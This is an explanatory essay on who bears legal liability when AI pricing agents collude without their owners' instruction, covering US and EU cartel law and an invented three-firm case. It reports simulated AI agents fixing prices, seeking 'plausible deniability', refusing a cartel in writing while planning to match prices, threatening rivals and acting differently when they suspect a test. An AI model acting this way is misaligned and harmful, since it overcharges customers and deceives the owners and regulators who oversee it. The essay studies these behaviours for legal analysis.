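# Assigning responsibility when AI agents collude without their owners' instruction

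## The problem, the parties and a worked case

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as setting prices or sending messages. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used software to set prices for decades. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes in *AI and collusion* (2026) how language models have made cheap automated pricing available to many more businesses. The newer software can also plan, email another firm and act on the reply without anyone watching.

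If several competing firms use such software, their AI agents may keep prices high together, either by exchanging messages or just by watching and responding to one another's prices. In experiments, AI agents have reached high prices in simulated markets without any instruction to collude, and *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026) reported price cooperation in a test by the AI company Anthropic. Collusion is uninstructed when the owners (the firms that deploy the AI agents and on whose behalf they act) neither asked for it nor knew of it, whether or not they had forbidden it. Customers still overpay, and an enforcer, a judge or a legislator then has to decide who is responsible.

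### Cartels and proof of harm

A cartel is a group of independent businesses that would ordinarily compete but have agreed to cooperate, typically to raise prices. The law firm Vinson & Elkins gives a similar definition. The plainest kind of cartel agreement is price fixing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023), a primer for investigators, rivals can fix prices without settling on a single figure, by agreeing on a minimum price or promising to warn each other before cutting a price. In US law, an agreement is a meeting of minds between rivals, which prosecutors may prove from emails and testimony or infer from a pattern of conduct.

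Collusion carries heavy penalties. Under the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, an individual can face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a company can be fined $100 million or twice the gain or loss from the offence, according to the Federal Trade Commission's guide *Price Fixing*. In the UK, a firm can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover.

US courts treat price fixing as illegal per se, which means that they condemn the agreement without asking what it did to the market. A prosecutor can therefore win a conviction without showing that anybody paid too much. The reasons go back to *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the mid-1930s, a group of oil companies bought up surplus "distress" gasoline to keep it from dragging down prices in the American Midwest. They argued that they had only removed a competitive evil and let prices return to a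 normal level. The U.S. Supreme Court did not accept this as a defence.

Much of its reasoning came from an earlier case, *United States v. Trenton Potteries* (1927), in which makers of about 82% of the country's vitreous pottery had agreed on prices. A price that is reasonable when rivals fix it may be unreasonable a year later because costs and demand have changed, and the agreement removes the competition that would have corrected it. To judge whether fixed prices were reasonable, a court would have to supervise them continuously and choose between rival theories of how an economy ought to work. The justices did not think the line between legal and criminal conduct should depend on such a choice. In the gasoline case, the Court added that conspirators could be guilty without having the power to control the market.

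An agreement that fails is therefore still a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes this jury instruction: "It is the agreement to act together that constitutes the crime."

One common justification for the rule fits AI agents less well than the others. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Antitrust Offenses* (2023) repeats the official view that cartels are almost always covert and serve only to restrict output and raise prices. That describes people who knowingly collude and hide it, but an AI agent that proposes a price floor in an ordinary business email is not obviously hiding anything. The *Trenton Potteries* reasoning does not depend on secrecy, however. It concerns the power to fix prices, which is as dangerous to buyers when software holds it as when sales managers do.

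Harm becomes relevant again when damages or fines are calculated. Private plaintiffs sue for three times the damages they suffered. For criminal fines, the sentencing guidelines start from affected commerce, meaning a firm's sales of the product whose price the cartel fixed, because loss is slow and costly to measure. The guidelines assume that price fixing gains cartel members 10% of the selling price on average, and that buyers lose more than that because some of them decide not to buy the product.

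### High prices without an agreement

Rivals can also keep prices high without agreeing to anything. Two petrol stations on opposite corners, for example, can read each other's signs, and each knows that the other will match a price cut within the hour. A cut would win few new customers and would lower the margin on sales to existing ones, so both stations keep charging more than they would if competition worked well. Economists and courts call this tacit collusion. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, a dispute between cigarette makers, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) described it as a process "not in itself unlawful" by which firms in a concentrated market may in effect share monopoly power.

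A driver filling a tank pays the same under either of the two kinds of collusion, but the law separates them by how the firms arrived at the price. In a 2015 appeal about the price of text messages, Judge Richard Posner held that tacit collusion does not violate the Sherman Act and added that it "probably shouldn't be" a violation. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust 101 Tacit Collusion* treats his remark as typical of where the debate has settled. Any ban would be difficult partly because firms also match rivals' prices when they compete hard. The FTC tells businesses that they may freely match competitors' discounts, as long as the decision is not based on an agreement. Prices can also rise together for innocent reasons, as wheat prices do after a drought.

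In *Brooke Group* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court had a further reason not to worry much about tacit collusion. Firms that never speak have to infer each other's intentions from price moves, and the Court thought such signals too blunt and too easy to misread for the arrangement to hold up well. That judgement was about human managers. Software can check every rival's price all day and answer a cut at once, in the same way every time, which removes much of the ambiguity. US law took shape around backroom deals, like the one two merchants contemplate in a smoky tavern at the start of Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), but programs that learn from market data can coordinate prices without such a deal.

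The CMA sorts collusion through software into four routes, which it takes from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke:

- People agree to collude and use software to carry the agreement out.
- Rivals feed confidential data to a shared system, which advises them all or sets their prices.
- Firms run programs that respond so predictably to one another that competition softens.
- Advanced AI systems with an instruction to maximise profit learn to coordinate, though no human intended it.

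Uninstructed collusion belongs mostly to the last of these. But if two AI agents make a deal by email, the result looks like a traditional cartel, except that no person took part.

### Who might answer

An AI agent cannot pay a fine or go to prison. Four kinds of party might do so in its place.

The owner is the first party to consider, because it earned the extra money. Enforcers have pursued firms for collusion through software before. The law firm Bristows recounts the case of Trod, an online seller of posters and frames, which agreed with its rival GB eye that neither would undercut the other on Amazon's UK marketplace. The CMA fined Trod £163,371, but in that case people had made the agreement and pricing software only carried it out.

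The next party after the owner is the developer, the company that trained the model the AI agent runs on. It may not know that a given customer uses the model to set prices. None of the enforcement cases that Bristows collects is against a developer of this kind.

A pricing vendor sells software, or a ready-made pricing agent, to several firms that may well compete with one another. Authorities have already acted against such vendors. In the United States, RealPage sold software that allegedly pooled landlords' private rental data and used it to recommend rents, and the company settled by accepting limits on its future conduct. In May 2026 the Danish competition authority issued a formal warning over an AI accounting assistant that benchmarked its users' fees. The assistant had suggested, for example, that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charged less than the local average.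 The CMA warns vendors that they may be held responsible for advising rivals on the basis of confidential information from each.

The last group is the staff who chose the AI agent, configured it or were supposed to watch it. The Justice Department prosecuted David Topkins personally for allegedly agreeing with competitors to use pricing algorithms and then instructing the software to follow the agreement, and he paid a $20,000 fine. Prosecutors must show that a defendant knowingly joined the conspiracy. This requirement is a serious obstacle when no member of staff knew of any conspiracy, though it was not much of one against Topkins, who was accused of writing the instructions.

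How much of the burden falls on each party depends on three legal devices. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relation between them, even if the liable party was not at fault. Under the employer's version, respondeat superior, a haulage company pays when its driver causes a crash on a delivery. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA tells businesses that they answer for an AI agent as they would for an employee, even if somebody else designed or supplied it. That guidance concerns consumer law, though. An employee is also a legal agent, meaning a person who acts for another with authority and under that other's control. Software is not a person, so the comparison needs justification.

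Compliance credit is a lighter charge or fine for a firm that had an effective programme to prevent and detect violations. US sentencing rules do this by subtracting points from the culpability score that helps set an organisation's fine.

Leniency reduces or removes a cartel member's penalty if it reports the cartel and cooperates with the authorities. In the US, according to FindLaw's *Antitrust Enforcement and The Consumer*, those whose information comes in time to be useful receive complete immunity. The CMA has recently opened its leniency policy to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

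### An invented case

The following case is invented. Firms A, B and C sell the same product online, and each has told its AI agent to maximise profit. A has a written policy that forbids contact with rivals about prices, but its AI agent emails the AI agents of B and C and proposes that nobody sell below $10. B's AI agent accepts. C's AI agent refuses in writing, then raises its price to match the other two. The market price rises from $9 to $10 and stays there for ten months. No person at the three firms asked for this, and none knows of it until month eleven, when A finds the emails through its monitoring.

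| Firm | What its AI agent did | Units sold at $10 | Affected commerce | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Proposed the $10 floor | 3 million | $30m | $3m |
| B | Accepted | 2 million | $20m | $2m |
| C | Refused, then matched the price | 1 million | $10m | $1m |

The overcharge is the extra $1 on each unit. That is 10% of the selling price, the average gain that the U.S. Sentencing Commission assumes, so the case is typical in that respect. The overcharge understates what buyers lost because it leaves out people who would have bought at $9 but not at $10.

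The case simplifies some of the facts. It assumes that the price would otherwise have stayed at $9, with costs and demand unchanged, whereas economists would argue over this in a real dispute. It also avoids a disagreement among US appeals courts over which sales count as affected commerce. One court counts every sale that a conspirator made within the scope of the conspiracy, two count only the sales that the conspiracy influenced, and two more presume that all sales count unless the defendant shows otherwise. Because every unit sold at $10 for ten months, A's $30 million and B's $20 million are the same under all of these approaches. C's $10 million counts toward a fine only if C took part in the conspiracy.

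C is in the case for that reason. Its customers paid the same extra dollar as everyone else's, and its prices would look just like B's on a chart. Only the emails distinguish the two firms. A is included because it did some of what a careful firm does. It had a rule, and its monitoring eventually worked. An investigator would want to know early on whether anyone had put the rule in the AI agent's instructions or only in a staff handbook that the agent never received.

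### The order of decisions

Anyone resolving a case like this must make seven decisions, and their order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. For example, if C did nothing unlawful, nobody needs to ask whether C's compliance programme was any good.

1. What happened? This takes in the emails and the price records, and also what each owner told its AI agent to do and not to do.
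2. Was it unlawful? B's acceptance and C's silent matching may well get different answers.
3. Whose act was it? A will point to its policy and say that the email was not A's doing.
4. Who shares it? A developer, a pricing vendor or a member of staff may have to bear part of what would otherwise fall on the owner.
5. What credit is due to A for a programme that caught the emails, but only after ten months of sales at $10?
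6. What does reporting earn? A can take the emails to the authorities in month eleven, and B, if it looks through its own records, might get there first.
7. Which penalties should the law choose, given that other firms will decide how closely to watch their own AI agents by looking at what happened to A, B and C?

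## Establish what the agents did and what their owners told them

Before any legal argument can start, an investigator looking into A, B and C needs to find out what each owner told its AI agent about rivals and how the agents coordinated. The form of coordination matters because private messages and matched public prices lead to very different cases.

An owner can tell its AI agent to collude, which is roughly what prosecutors accused David Topkins of doing with his pricing software. It can also give the agent a profit goal without mentioning rivals, or it can forbid collusion. Almost all the experiments so far use only a profit goal. Many businesses probably do the same, since someone setting up a pricing tool is likely to be thinking about margins rather than antitrust law.

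*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) prints a typical system prompt of this sort (the standing instruction an AI agent receives before it starts work). The prompt makes the agent a firm's pricing manager, sets the goal of maximising cumulative profit over the long run, and adds a few facts about the market, such as unit cost and the number of sellers. It contains nothing about undercutting, coordination or competitors' strategies.

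Researchers suspected that a profit goal might be enough to produce collusion before AI agents of this kind existed. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built a simulated market in which two sellers' programs learned to set prices by trial and error, with no way of communicating. The programs ended up charging more than competing sellers would. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put AI agents running GPT-4 into the same market with a plain-English instruction to maximise long-run profit. These agents also reached high prices, and much faster. Small changes in the wording of the instruction affected how high the prices went.

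Most later experiments reuse this market and its benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single company would charge if it owned every seller. Researchers score a market by its profit, from 0 for the profit at the competitive price to 1 for the profit at the monopoly price.

### AI agents that can send messages

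Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each run by an AI agent that tried to maximise its own seller's profit. All the sellers paid the same wholesale price. When the researchers opened a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches, which amounts to dividing up the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Anthropic does not report how many times it ran the game, so the result shows that such collusion can happen but not how often.

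*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* had three buyers and three sellers, all AI agents, trade in an auction for eight rounds with the goal of maximising their cumulative profit. The prompt gave them a chat channel, which it compared to WhatsApp, and the option to stay silent. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each game for illegality out of ten. The share of games that scored seven or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36%. In one game, a Grok 4 seller proposed that the sellers take turns winning the highest bid, and it told another seller to sit out when trading would be unprofitable.

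Those percentages do not measure how often sellers fixed prices with each other. The scores depend on o3's assessment of what is illegal, and o3 was also one of the models tested. It gave nine out of ten to a seller that repeatedly arranged with one buyer to trade at 52. That may well break the rules of a sealed-bid auction, but in most markets a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are just negotiating. The models also date from 2025, and several have successors.

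Tests by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, come closer to the invented case. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each model runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email its rivals, trade with them and send them money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five runs in which Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 competed. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. The three models behaved much like A, B and C, respectively, though they all had the same goal and could email one another.

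Andon Labs notes that five runs are very few. In other business simulations, which the company keeps internal, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other AI agents as Opus 4.8 did. This does not fully explain the difference, because the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

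Some of what these models wrote would be very damaging if a sales manager had written it. Early in one run, Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.8 considered whether it was about to engage in collusion that somebody might report. It decided that the simulation allowed this, agreed to the plan by email and raised the prices of its core drinks by about 34%. It later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". In other runs, it threatened rivals with a price war if they cut their prices.

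Opus 4.8 also sometimes declined to collude, on the grounds that it was risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, gave ethical reasons for declining. The difference matters to an owner because a model that refrains only to avoid punishment may collude when it seems that nobody will punish it.

Andon Labs ran another round in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act and later proposed price floors and a division of products between sellers. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The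 Japanese site TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The $11,182 that some outlets presented as Opus 5's winning total comes from a separate test in which it had no competitors.

Broken truces still belong in an investigator's file, since US law punishes even an agreement that fails.

These results may not fully carry over to a real business, because the models often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model's awareness of being tested was significant and not always stated. This awareness could make a model more likely to overcharge customers if it believes they are imaginary, or less likely if it suspects that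 its ethics are being tested.

### AI agents that see only prices

Closing the private channel did not restore competition in Anthropic's game. The AI agents watched a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

In Lee's far more detailed experiment, four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Lee repeated the game 20 times for each of 11 combinations of models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, using each company's cheapest tier. When all four sellers ran on Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers running on GPT captured none of it because, in 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away.

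Mixing models from different vendors, as real competitors often will, made little difference on average. Mixed markets scored 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a gap that chance could easily explain. The particular models in the mix seemed to matter more. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and settled at a higher price than the others, and a market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers scored 0.73, about three times the score of DeepSeek alone. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly more competitive than the average single-model market. Lee warns that the evidence for the pairings lies in their overall pattern, because no single pairing remains significant after correcting for the testing of seven mixes.

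In the market that Gemini and DeepSeek shared, the Gemini sellers pulled the price up, but the DeepSeek sellers gained more from it. The Gemini sellers held their price at 1.85 while the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less, which moved about a quarter of the monopolist's extra profit to DeepSeek. An investigator who targets the firm with the highest profits may therefore pick a follower that never raised its price.

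Other results suggest that this silent collusion is easily disturbed. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, paired AI agents built on an open DeepSeek model and ran each set-up ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. Two agents with the same instructions and data settled at about $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. That gap fell to 10% when one agent was told to pursue only immediate profit, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. An AI agent facing an older trial-and-error program never reached a stable high price. When a larger version of the model faced a smaller one, though, the larger set the price, the smaller followed, and the gap stayed at 21%.

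Even "fragile" collusion between mismatched AI agents could make buyers overpay by as much as the customers of an ordinary price-fixing ring. A 10% price increase is close to the gain that the US sentencing guidelines assume for an average cartel, and the rise from $9 to $10 in the invented case is 11%.

Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with lifts of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers. These figures need adjusting because they all use the two-seller competitive price as the baseline, and the competitive price falls as more sellers compete. In the same market, it is about $1.37 for three sellers, according to Lee and Park's *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), and $1.33 for four, according to Lee. The same formula gives about $1.31 for five.

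| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Lift over the two-seller baseline | Lift over the market's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 3% | 15% |

On the adjusted figures, a market with four sellers is about as overpriced as a market with two. Part of the original claim still holds, because four sellers took much longer than two to settle and five never settled within the 1,000 periods. But a defendant could not safely argue that a market must have been competitive because it had four or five AI agents.

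### What else the owner decided

An investigator should read the whole system prompt, not only the lines about rivals. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two AI agents told to maximise immediate profit charged the competitive price, while two told to consider future profit as well charged 22% more. Neither instruction mentioned collusion. A manager who writes "long-run profit" into a prompt is unlikely to see this as a decision about competition law, but it may greatly affect what customers pay.

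Instructions to make a profit also vary in how forceful they are. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had Claude run a real shop in its office and told it to generate profits by stocking popular products. BusinessDay reported that in a later simulated test, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and Futurism described how the same model formed a cartel when it met rivals in the Arena. A reference page titled *Andon Labs* quotes an Arena prompt that threatened underperforming AI agents with shutdown. These prompts were given to different models in different tests, so comparing them cannot show how much of the collusion came from the wording. An investigator would still want to know whether an owner had told an agent to do "whatever it takes".

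The July round of the Arena used an odder goal, to make more money than the other models. Few owners would set that goal, since a business normally wants to earn more whether or not its competitors do too. The goal may also have distorted the results. If everyone raises prices, everyone earns more and nobody gets ahead, so a model that has to finish first has a good reason to propose a truce and then break it. The 11 broken truces fit that explanation. With an ordinary profit goal, the same models might have kept their truces for longer, which would be worse for buyers.

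The prompt in the auction study also described each AI agent as solely an execution algorithm and stated that a separate system handled risk checks. Many real deployments could include a similar line for good reason, since companies do separate trading from compliance. But an AI agent that reads such a line has grounds to treat legality as somebody else's job. If the separate system does not exist or never looks at the agents' messages, nothing in the firm is checking them.

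The owner, or whoever set up the software on its behalf, also decides what data the AI agent sees and how often it acts. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested the effect of these choices in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer, which ordinarily pushes prices down to cost. AI agents that received raw price histories, including their rivals' prices, and chose a new price every period were able to keep prices high. Other agents worked from summaries of past results and only periodically chose a range of prices to draw from. When these agents faced each other, their prices fell towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the prompt and the model is not enough, so an investigator should also ask for the configuration of the data feed.

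Some changes of wording matter less. Lee and Park added a sentence to some prompts saying that a lower price may increase sales, and it made no statistically significant difference to any of the three commercial models they tested. That sentence was only a hint. Experiments with outright bans have had mixed results, which affect how much credit a compliance programme deserves.

### How far each record can be trusted

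The system prompt is the best evidence of what the owner told the agent, as long as the investigator obtains the version in use when the prices rose. A pricing vendor, rather than the owner, may have written the prompt.

Message logs are the best evidence of contact, but a keyword search could easily miss the relevant messages. Fable 5 reasoned about "market stabilization", and the AI agents in the July round wrote to each other under human pseudonyms. Somebody has to read the messages and work out which firm each sender belonged to. Finding no incriminating messages also proves little if the AI agents had another way to signal, as Anthropic's agents did with the listings board.

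Price histories show whether customers overpaid and when it began, but they are poor evidence of how it came about. In Lee's experiment, the GPT sellers charged more than a cartel would have, which gained the firms nothing. On a chart, their prices might look like those of a very greedy cartel. But their notes contained hardly any strategic language, and each seller mostly kept its price close to the others' and adjusted it when the gap grew too wide.

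The reasoning text that many models write before they act does not necessarily reflect what produced the decision, so Lee treats the AI agents' notes as description, not as proof of how they chose their prices. This text is still the most tempting record to rely on, because it can describe a plan as illegal, which human conspirators seldom do in writing.

Lee and Park tested how well reasoning text exposes collusion. They ran nine models through 300-round pricing games with two or three sellers and compared what each model wrote with the prices it set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive, scoring 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three. It openly stated cooperative aims and priced to match, so an official who read its reasoning would have found the collusion. GPT-5 also kept prices above the competitive level, scoring 0.56 and 0.27. Its account of whom it was reacting to matched its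 behaviour better than any other model's, so an auditor looking for suspicious reasoning would probably have passed over it. Lee and Park conclude that authorities have to examine price outcomes and cannot rely on reasoning text alone. Their method is coarse because it classifies each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral partly by looking for certain words, and they had only six runs per model with three sellers. Even so, one collusive model whose reasoning raises no alarm is enough to support their conclusion.

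The agents' notes can also make sellers look more collusive than they were, so a prosecutor who searched Lee's files for incriminating words would have picked the wrong defendants. In half of the DeepSeek markets, the sellers ended up near the competitive price but still described the result in their notes as tacit collusion. Words beginning with "collud-" or "collusion" appeared in 34% of DeepSeek's notes, against 23% of Gemini's and 21% of Claude's, although DeepSeek's markets were much less collusive. In four Gemini runs, every seller stuck at 3.00 and earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the sellers praised a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

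Reasoning text works best as a lead that other records can confirm. The Opus 4.8 episode is persuasive because the records agree: the model wrote that it was going to collude, the proposal was accepted by email, and drink prices then rose by about a third. Notes that an AI agent writes to itself and later rereads deserve somewhat more weight than reasoning it doesn't save. In Lee's set-up, the agent carried over only such notes and a table of recent results from one period to the next, so each note was an input to the next price as well as a comment on the last one.

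An agent's reasoning text may also become harder to use as evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's reasoning text is denser and harder to interpret than earlier models', with more jargon and occasional foreign words mid-sentence.

### Evidence from real markets

All the collusion by language models described so far took place in simulations. Keppo and colleagues write that firms began pricing with language models too recently to have generated much public data. They mention that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but that is not evidence of collusion. The Danish warning about an accounting assistant concerned a real product, but not AI agents making deals with each other.

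The closest field evidence comes from studies of older pricing software. Lee summarises work by Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Musolff (2022) found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. These findings suggest that the behaviour seen in simulations could also occur in real markets. However, the studies concern simpler programs, and we cannot tell from margins what anyone told the software to do.

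It is therefore still unknown whether AI agents built on language models have colluded in a real market without instructions. Decision-makers can reasonably treat this as a serious possibility, because models from several companies have colluded in several kinds of simulated market when given only a profit goal. The experiments cannot be used to estimate how common such collusion is, because they use few runs, simplified customers and model versions that will soon be out of date.

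### The file on A, B and C

In the invented case, the system prompts of B and C contain a profit goal and nothing about rivals. A's position depends on where it put its ban on contact with rivals. If the ban was in the AI agent's prompt, A forbade the collusion and its agent disobeyed. If the ban was only in the handbook, A gave its agent the same instructions B gave its own. A's lawyers will cite the policy either way, so the investigator should ask for the prompt before hearing their account.

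For A and B, the prices bear the emails out, and nobody needs the reasoning text to establish what happened between them.

C's case is harder, and something similar has come up in testing. The news site NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 responded to a cartel invitation by writing that it would not enter "any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. C's agent may have done the same, and its reasoning text, if C kept any, is the obvious place to look.

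The timing of the price changes is a firmer test. If C's AI agent had raised its price to $10 before A and B changed their public prices, it would almost certainly have got that figure from the email. But C raised its price after they did, as a seller would also do if it had never seen the email and was only watching the market. The records are therefore consistent with two accounts of C. In one, its AI agent turned the offer down and then reacted to public prices. In the other, it raised its price with more confidence because it knew from the email that A meant to hold at $10.

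## Decide whether the conduct was an unlawful agreement

A firm is responsible for its AI agent's cartel only if the conduct legally counts as a cartel. The file contains an offer and an acceptance between A and B, and shows that C refused in writing but then set a matching price. Parallel prices alone are not unlawful under US or EU law. Each system requires something different in addition, so the outcome for C may differ between them.

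### What US law requires beyond parallel prices

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts treat all three as a single requirement of agreement. The usual definition comes from *American Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1946), where the Supreme Court looked for "a unity of purpose", a shared understanding or a meeting of minds. Sethi recounts in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that three cigarette makers with about 90% of the market had all raised their list prices to $6.85 per thousand on the same day, while their costs were falling. The Court accepted that a course of dealings, as well as words, can show a conspiracy.

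Taken literally, that definition also covers tacit collusion, which the Court called lawful in *Brooke Group*. Two petrol stations that match each other's prices may have an understanding without ever discussing it. Courts distinguish tacit collusion from an unlawful agreement by looking for evidence of how the understanding came about. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, and their main evidence was that all the companies had stayed out. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough for the lawsuit to proceed, because companies that independently read the market the same way would have behaved identically.

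A plaintiff therefore needs what lawyers call plus factors, such as conduct against a firm's own interest, an invitation to collude or an exchange of information. In practice, plaintiffs who succeed almost always have evidence that the rivals communicated, as *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) points out.

The communication need not contain a promise. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), a Washington estate agent gave a dinner for competitors and told them that he would raise his commission from 6% to 7% and did not care what they did. Several of them began charging 7%, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. Sethi classes this as a tacit agreement. Nobody exchanged assurances, but the firms coordinated through a private announcement that was avoidable and did nothing for customers.

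### What EU law requires

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between undertakings, the economic units that EU competition law holds liable. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms reach no agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Each firm must decide its policy independently. It may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or are likely to do, but it may not have contact with them that influences their conduct or discloses its own plans.

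Competitors can break the law with very little contact. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed cutting the payments they made to dealers. The Court held that a single meeting could be enough and that the authority did not have to show any effect on consumer prices. It also confirmed that a firm that exchanges information with rivals and stays active in the market is presumed to take that information into account when it decides what to do, unless the firm proves otherwise.

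If there was no contact, an EU authority is in much the same position as an American plaintiff. The Court of Justice held in the *Wood Pulp* case (1993) that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

### Whether software can agree

Judges developed both tests with people in mind. In *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, Asil and Wollmann argue that software can satisfy the American test. In their example, a language model that sets prices for one firm emails the pricing manager of its only competitor and offers to match a 20% increase, and the manager agrees. When they put a similar proposal to ChatGPT in 2023, it accepted on its company's behalf. In other sessions, it said it had no authority to accept, or it recommended negotiating within antitrust law. Later business simulations are better evidence that AI agents make and accept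 such offers, because nobody asked those agents for a yes or no, so the article's lasting contribution is its legal argument.

Two firms that each want profit for themselves can still have a unity of purpose. Asil and Wollmann argue that if a deal leaves the firms' total profit below its maximum, both firms could earn more by moving to the prices that maximize it and dividing the gain. That works only if they have some way to divide it. But *American Tobacco* does not require the most profitable cartel possible, and a $10 price floor that raises both firms' profits is a common enough purpose. Outward assent makes an agreement even if one party privately plans to cheat, so the broken truces in the vending simulations would still count.

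The harder objection is that an agreement requires a meeting of minds, and a machine has no mind. Asil and Wollmann offer four arguments against this objection, two of which concern the purpose of the statute. The first is that *American Tobacco* put the result of a combination above its form, so a court that excused a price-fixing email because software sent it would be putting form above result. The second is that excusing the email would give firms a reason to hand their pricing to software, since they could keep the profits of collusion without the liability. These are good reasons to want software to count as a party to an agreement, but they do not show that it meets the definition.

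Another argument starts from the computing pioneer Alan Turing's observation that people infer thought in one another from outward behaviour. Courts infer agreements in the same way, from an offer, an acceptance and the authority to change the price. Asil and Wollmann see no reason to treat software differently when it supplies all three.

Their remaining argument comes from contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. According to its drafters, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. This is the most useful of the four arguments in the case of A and B because it covers a deal with software at both ends, whereas Asil and Wollmann's example has a human manager on one side. Its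 weakness is that legislatures passed the Act to make online sales enforceable, not to define a felony, and the Act treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. Even so, if the AI agents of A and B could have bound their owners to a supply contract by email, it would be odd to hold that they could not fix a price the same way.

### Whether software can intend

A criminal prosecutor must also prove intent, which a civil plaintiff does not have to do. Under *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), acting with knowledge of the probable consequences can count as intent, but carelessness does not.

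Asil and Wollmann begin by noting that, in a price-fixing case, the statute requires the prosecutor to show only that the defendant knew there was an agreement and knew that it fixed prices, not that the defendant wished to harm anyone. A model that describes price fixing as illegal and later proposes it, as Fable 5 did, would seem to have that knowledge, provided that its reasoning text is a reasonably accurate account of what produced its decision.

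Courts have convicted companies even when no single employee had a guilty mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a clerk processed several cheques for one customer that together exceeded $10,000, the level at which the bank had to file a report. A different employee knew about the reporting rule but not about the cheques. The court added their knowledge together and held the bank guilty. Some other appeals courts have resisted this doctrine, and it is of limited help here because it combines what employees knew. Nobody at A or B knew anything about the emails, so a court would have no knowledge to combine unless it first counted what the AI agents knew.

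Their last comparison is with psychopaths, whom courts convict even though they know the criminal law's rules without feeling morally bound by them. This answers the objection that guilt requires a conscience, but it doesn't resolve the more basic doubt about whether software knows anything.

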